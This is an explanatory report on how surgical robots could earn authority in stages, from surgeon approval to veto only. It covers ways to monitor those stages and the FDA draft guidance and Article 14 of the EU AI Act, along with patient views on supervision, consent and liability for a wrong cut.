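Moving from requiring the surgeon's approval to allowing only a veto is a larger change than it looks, because the surgeon's silence then counts as permission, even if the surgeon is just busy. The machine should qualify for this stage on the accuracy of its own proposals, and errors that surgeons caught should count against it. In gallbladder surgery, where four approvals per operation may be enough, the time saved by skipping them might not justify the risk.

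The hospital and the developer should set the thresholds before the first trial, because after years of work it is tempting to explain away a bad result or to advance after a good month.

One wrong cut should suspend the machine's authority immediately. For less serious events, such as a surgeon having to stop the tool, a hospital could use a cumulative sum. *Institutional proficiency and learning curves in robotic-assisted thoracoscopic surgery* used this method to follow surgeons who were learning robotic chest surgery. After each operation, the hospital updates a running score S, which never goes below zero:

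S(new) = max(0, S + w)

Suppose stopping the tool in 1% of operations is acceptable and 3% is not. Then w is ln(0.03/0.01) = 1.10 after an operation with a stop and ln(0.97/0.99) = −0.02 after one without. With a limit of 1.5, two stops would trigger a review if fewer than 35 uneventful operations separated them. Even at the acceptable rate of 1%, about 30% of first stops would be followed by a second soon enough to trigger a review, so the limit is suitable for starting an investigation but too strict for withdrawing authority automatically.

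A hospital may also need to reduce a robot's authority when the team working with it changes, even if the robot itself is the same. In the chest surgery study, equipment malfunctions became more common as less experienced assistants joined the team.

### How surgical trainees earn independence

Surgical trainees gain independence in similar stages. They watch, then operate with a senior surgeon beside them, then with one nearby, and finally alone. They earn independence separately for each type of operation, so a trainee who can remove an appendix alone may still need supervision to remove a gallbladder.

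Trainee surgeons don't have to complete 3,000 operations without a failure first, as a machine might, because a senior surgeon has other evidence about them. The surgeon can ask which tube the trainee intends to cut and why, and knows from experience how skill in ordinary cases carries over to unusual ones. A trainee who meets strange anatomy will usually recognise that it is strange. Nobody should assume the same of a machine, given the soft-tissue robot's results of 20 out of 20 on familiar cases and one out of 15 on unfamiliar ones. A shorter trial would be easier to justify for a robot that had been shown to recognise unfamiliar anatomy and stop.

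A software fault can also do more harm than a surgeon's blind spot, because it can affect patients in every hospital that uses the software, not just one surgeon's patients. But those hospitals can combine their results, so a hundred of them would need only 30 operations each to reach 3,000.

Patient outcomes can be a misleading measure of both surgeons and robots. Nagy and Haidegger note that expert surgeons may have higher patient death rates than beginners because they accept riskier patients. A robot that operates only on easy cases will look safer than the surgeons who treat everyone else, so a fair comparison needs similar patients.

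### Whether supervised results predict unsupervised ones

A robot that does well under supervision might do much worse without it, because a good supervisor prevents its mistakes from reaching the patient. The better the supervisor, the less useful patients' outcomes are for judging the robot itself. Suppose a robot proposes a wrong cut 1% of the time. If the surgeon catches 40% of these, 0.6% of cuts are wrong, and removing the surgeon raises the rate to 1%. If the surgeon catches 95%, 0.05% of cuts are wrong, and removing the surgeon raises the rate twentyfold, to 1%.

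This is a strong argument against using outcomes alone, but it is weaker if the hospital records what the machine proposed before anyone corrected it, as it would during silent running and approval. Reviewers would then have to decide which rejected plans were wrong. Counting every rejection as an error would overstate the machine's errors, since surgeons in the gallbladder experiment rejected 23% of the correct suggestions.

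Takeovers are harder to judge because nobody knows what the machine would have done next. Developers can partly solve this by recreating the situation on a phantom and letting the robot continue.

A supervisor also helps in ways that a record of rejected plans would not show. Surgeons choose suitable patients, clear the tissue until the ducts are easy to see, and deal with small problems before the robot encounters them. Hospitals can repeat the planted-error tests regularly to check whether the catch rate has fallen. Developers can also test the robot on tissue that a surgeon has prepared less carefully.

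When a machine is ready to move from the approval stage to the veto-only stage, a hospital could randomly assign suitable operations to one stage or the other. Any difference in near misses or operating time would then probably be due to the change in authority. Duct injuries are so rare that comparing their rates would require tens of thousands of patients.

Some uncertainty would remain, because no supervised trial can reproduce an emergency with nobody there to help. The last stage in the table is therefore veto only, and operating without a supervisor would need evidence that these trials cannot provide.

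## What regulators and patients ask for

Neither American nor European regulators appear to have specified which surgical steps a machine must not take without a person's approval. The FDA has drafted guidance on surgical robots that leaves out autonomous ones. A European law requires human oversight but doesn't specify when a surgical machine needs approval. Patients were more definite in a 2026 interview study, where all 50 participants expected the surgeon to be in the room and few were willing to let a robot make decisions that could leave them disabled.

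### The FDA's draft guidance

In September 2026 the FDA published a 50-page draft on what manufacturers should submit before they sell a robotically assisted surgical device. The draft includes system stability and delay, instrument control, visualisation, software, cybersecurity, clinical data, labelling and training (Kelly, 2026, *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*). Several of these would also matter to someone supervising an autonomous robot. For example, a delayed image leaves the supervisor less time to stop a wrong cut.

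However, the draft applies only to teleoperated systems that a qualified practitioner directly controls or supervises, according to *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems* (2026), a summary by the insurer Medmarc. It excludes autonomous systems and those whose console is outside the operating room, although the FDA says some of its advice may be relevant to them.

This description leaves it unclear where a bone-milling robot belongs. The surgeon approves the plan and watches, which sounds like supervision, but the machine cuts by itself. Robots that treat strokes from inside the blood vessels are easier to place. The draft seems to exclude them twice, because it also leaves out robotic catheters. ARPA-H, the US health research agency, announced in August 2026 that it would spend up to $175.3 million over five years on autonomous surgical robots, including this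 kind.

RAPS's *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance* reports that industry and patient groups want fewer cybersecurity requirements, consistency with the FDA's other guidance, and answers about animal testing and simulation. In a letter dated 23 November, the Advanced Medical Technology Association, which represents device manufacturers, asked for guidance that is "more risk based and less prescriptive", in the words of a Targeted News Service headline.

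Basing requirements on risk would suit autonomous robots, since moving a camera and closing scissors call for very different evidence. Making the guidance less prescriptive is more worrying, because a manufacturer allowed to design its own test of human review could plant only obvious errors and report that surgeons catch nearly all of them.

### The December workshop and the generative AI paper

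The FDA discussed autonomous robots separately at its workshop on 2 and 3 December. *Evaluating Benefit-Risk in Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous or Remote Teleoperation Capabilities* (FDA, 2026) describes the purpose as learning from manufacturers, clinicians, patients and others about their experience with such devices. Medmarc lists terminology, technical considerations, benefits and risks, and future policy among the topics. The agency is still discussing terminology, so rules about when a robot should wait are probably some way off. But *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that AI and surgical robots are both among the agency's guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year, which began in October.

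In August, the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper that deals with autonomy more directly, but only for devices that use generative AI. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation whose members include device manufacturers, supports the paper's two measures, which are a device's independence and the consequences of a wrong output. The most independent systems the Chamber mentions can initiate clinical orders. A pharmacist can often cancel a mistaken order before it reaches the patient. For a surgical cut, the FDA would also need to ask whether anyone could notice the error in time.

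Software updates are also difficult to regulate. As SAGES, the surgeons' society, points out in a 2025 white paper on AI regulation, regulators designed the existing device classes for products with fixed functions. The FDA now lets manufacturers seek advance authorisation for planned software changes. That is reasonable for an update that improves tissue recognition. But an update that lets a robot cut unless the surgeon objects, when it previously had to wait for approval, should need a new review even if it changes only one line of code.

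### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires manufacturers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate, those people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, override it, and stop the system in a safe state.

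An AI system counts as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that an outside body must assess before sale. A robot like SRT-H, the gallbladder robot, would be high-risk if a company sold it for use on patients. A milling robot that only follows a fixed path might not count as AI, even though its cuts are just as permanent.

The duties in Article 14 of the EU AI Act were originally due to apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them by up to a year. On either timetable, they do not yet bind makers of surgical robots.

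*Workshop at ICRA 2024*, the programme for a session at a robotics conference, describes the Act as requiring continuous human supervision and the ability to stop or modify what the system does. This is a little stricter than the article itself, which requires oversight in proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. The organisers conclude that a surgical robot will have to switch seamlessly between autonomous work and teleoperation, though the Act does not specify how quickly.

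The requirement to halt in a safe state is useful because it rules out a stop button that makes the robot release a clamped artery. The provision on automation bias is weaker because awareness alone is unlikely to protect patients. Flawed advice misled even doctors trained to evaluate AI. A manufacturer could comply more convincingly by measuring how many wrong plans surgeons reject.

| Document | Status in early December 2026 | Position on human control | When must the machine wait? |
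|---|---|---|---|
| FDA draft on surgical robots | Draft | A practitioner controls or supervises the robot | Leaves out autonomous robots |
| FDA paper on generative AI | Discussion paper | Grades devices by independence and consequences | Sets no requirements |
| Article 14 of the EU AI Act | Law, but not yet in application for medical devices | People must be able to oversee, override and stop the system | Specifies this only for remote biometric identification |

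The exception in the last row shows that lawmakers can write specific rules. When an AI system identifies someone remotely, for instance from their face, Article 14 generally forbids the user from acting on the match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, but the Act has no similar rule for cutting a duct.

A rule that every medical device must wait for a person before acting would also cover implanted defibrillators, whose patients could die during the wait. Guidance for a particular type of device avoids this problem, so it is a better place for such a rule.

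### What patients say

For *Patients’ perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery*, Wu, Varnado and colleagues (2026) interviewed 50 adults who had recently had surgery at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, some of them with a surgeon-controlled robot. The video interviews usually lasted 45 to 60 minutes and began with a short introduction to existing robots and the semi-autonomous ones in development. Participants then answered open questions and rated their willingness on a five-point scale.

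Overall, 56% of participants were "quite a bit" or "extremely" willing to have semi-autonomous surgery. The figure fell to 43% if the robot controlled the instruments (46% in the paper's abstract) and to 14% if it controlled decisions that could cause a disability. Participants were also more willing to have a robot remove their appendix than operate on their brain.

These answers fit the idea that authority should depend on the harm a mistake could do. But they do not show that 43% would accept a robot making an irreversible cut. Patients might have taken "control over instruments" to mean either holding tissue or closing scissors. The questions also did not distinguish a robot that cuts after the surgeon approves from one that cuts without approval.

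The overall figure of 56% is also imprecise. With 50 participants, the share among similar patients could easily be anywhere from about 42% to 70%. Fewer than one in ten of the people contacted took part, and the interviewers first described several benefits of the technology, which may have made participants more favourable. But Wu and colleagues counted "somewhat willing" as low willingness, so some of the other 44% were not refusing outright.

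Participants agreed much more about supervision. They all expected the surgeon to be physically present, even while the robot was operating, and they expected the surgeon to oversee decisions and intervene if necessary. One woman worried about a glitch that might make it "too late for the surgeon to correct". Others feared that surgeons who relied on robots would lose the skill to finish an operation by hand. Wu and colleagues consider this fear justified, citing evidence that doctors who had used AI during colonoscopies became worse at finding growths without it.

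Participants wanted a surgeon in the room, but some also hoped that robots could bring specialised surgery to small hospitals. One woman who hoped for this had travelled four hours for her own surgery. If the specialist still has to be there, the robot will not save that journey. A local surgeon who could take over might be an acceptable compromise, since participants valued the surgeon's knowledge and ability to step in. The hospital would have to check that the local surgeon could finish the operation.

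### What consent should disclose

Wu and colleagues also asked which of 18 kinds of information patients would need before agreeing to semi-autonomous surgery. These are some of the answers:

| Information | Share who wanted it |
|---|---|
| How the robot will be used | 98% |
| The risk of unexpected complications | 88% |
| The team's experience with robotic surgery | 86% |
| The kind of control the robot will have | 78% |
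| The robot's level of autonomy | 74% |
| How the surgeon will deal with a system failure | 74% |
| Alternatives to the robot | 74% |
| How many times the robot has performed the operation | 70% |

Nearly everyone wanted to know what the robot would do, and about three-quarters asked how autonomous it would be. A plain account of the irreversible steps would answer the first question and much of the second. Before a gallbladder removal, the surgeon could explain that the robot will suggest which tube to cut and wait for approval, and that nobody can stop the blades once they start to close. Before a kidney operation, the surgeon should also explain that healthy tissue will hide much of the tumour, so approval will depend partly on the software's estimate of where the tumour is.

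Participants compared telling a patient that a robot will take part in an operation to telling them that a trainee will. Patients would want to know the same things about a robot as about a trainee: which steps it will perform, how often it has done them before, and who will be watching. Many participants also wanted the right to refuse the robot. A hospital that offers no other way of having the operation should say so early enough for the patient to go elsewhere.

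Patients need accurate information, which is difficult to provide when even specialists describe the technology differently. Jacobs (2026), in *Rapid AI Integration in Surgery Raises Safety and Governance Concerns*, argues that patients must understand who or what is operating and who is accountable if something goes wrong. But the article also puts robot-assisted surgery at Level 4, although no robot in the count of FDA clearances up to 2023 was above Level 3. It says that a robot has removed a gallbladder autonomously, without mentioning that the best-known demonstration covered only the clipping and cutting and used organs taken from pigs. A patient who heard only those claims would think the technology is much more established than it is.

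### Who answers for a wrong cut

Jacobs, a surgeon, asks whether the surgeon, the hospital, the manufacturer or the programmer should be accountable when an AI-driven system harms someone. Jacobs does not choose among them but urges the profession to settle the question before an accident forces it to.

The argument for holding the surgeon responsible is that the surgeon knows the patient, chose to use the robot and could have refused the plan. This is convincing only if the surgeon could have seen the error in time to stop the tool. Holding surgeons responsible could also encourage manufacturers to add approval prompts mainly to shift blame, since each click would record the surgeon's agreement.

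The manufacturer decides how fast the tool moves, what the screen shows and when the machine prompts the surgeon. It can also correct a fault in every hospital at once. If surgeons could not realistically have stopped the cut, the manufacturer should usually be held responsible for it. Manufacturers could reasonably object that they do not choose the patients or control how hospitals use their robots.

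The main reason to hold the hospital responsible is that it decides who supervises the robot, how much training they get and whether someone at the bedside can take over. If it asks one surgeon to watch two operations at once, it should share the blame for a late response. It has a good defence if the manufacturer misled it about the robot's error rate or the time needed to stop it.

The law sometimes blames the operator for a failure that lay partly in the system's design. After the fatal Uber crash in Tempe, prosecutors charged the car's operator but not the company, although Uber had programmed the car to delay braking without alerting her. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was partly at fault, because an attentive operator could probably have acted in time. A supervisor who was watching but had no time to act would have a much stronger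 defence. Civil claims can reach beyond the operator. The patients in the TruDi lawsuits are suing over the navigation system, even though a surgeon made every movement.

A new European product liability directive should make it easier to bring claims against manufacturers. It treats software as a product and applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. Courts will be able to order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume that a product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. For a surgical robot, that evidence could include logs of what the surgeon saw before approving a cut and how long the surgeon then had to stop it.
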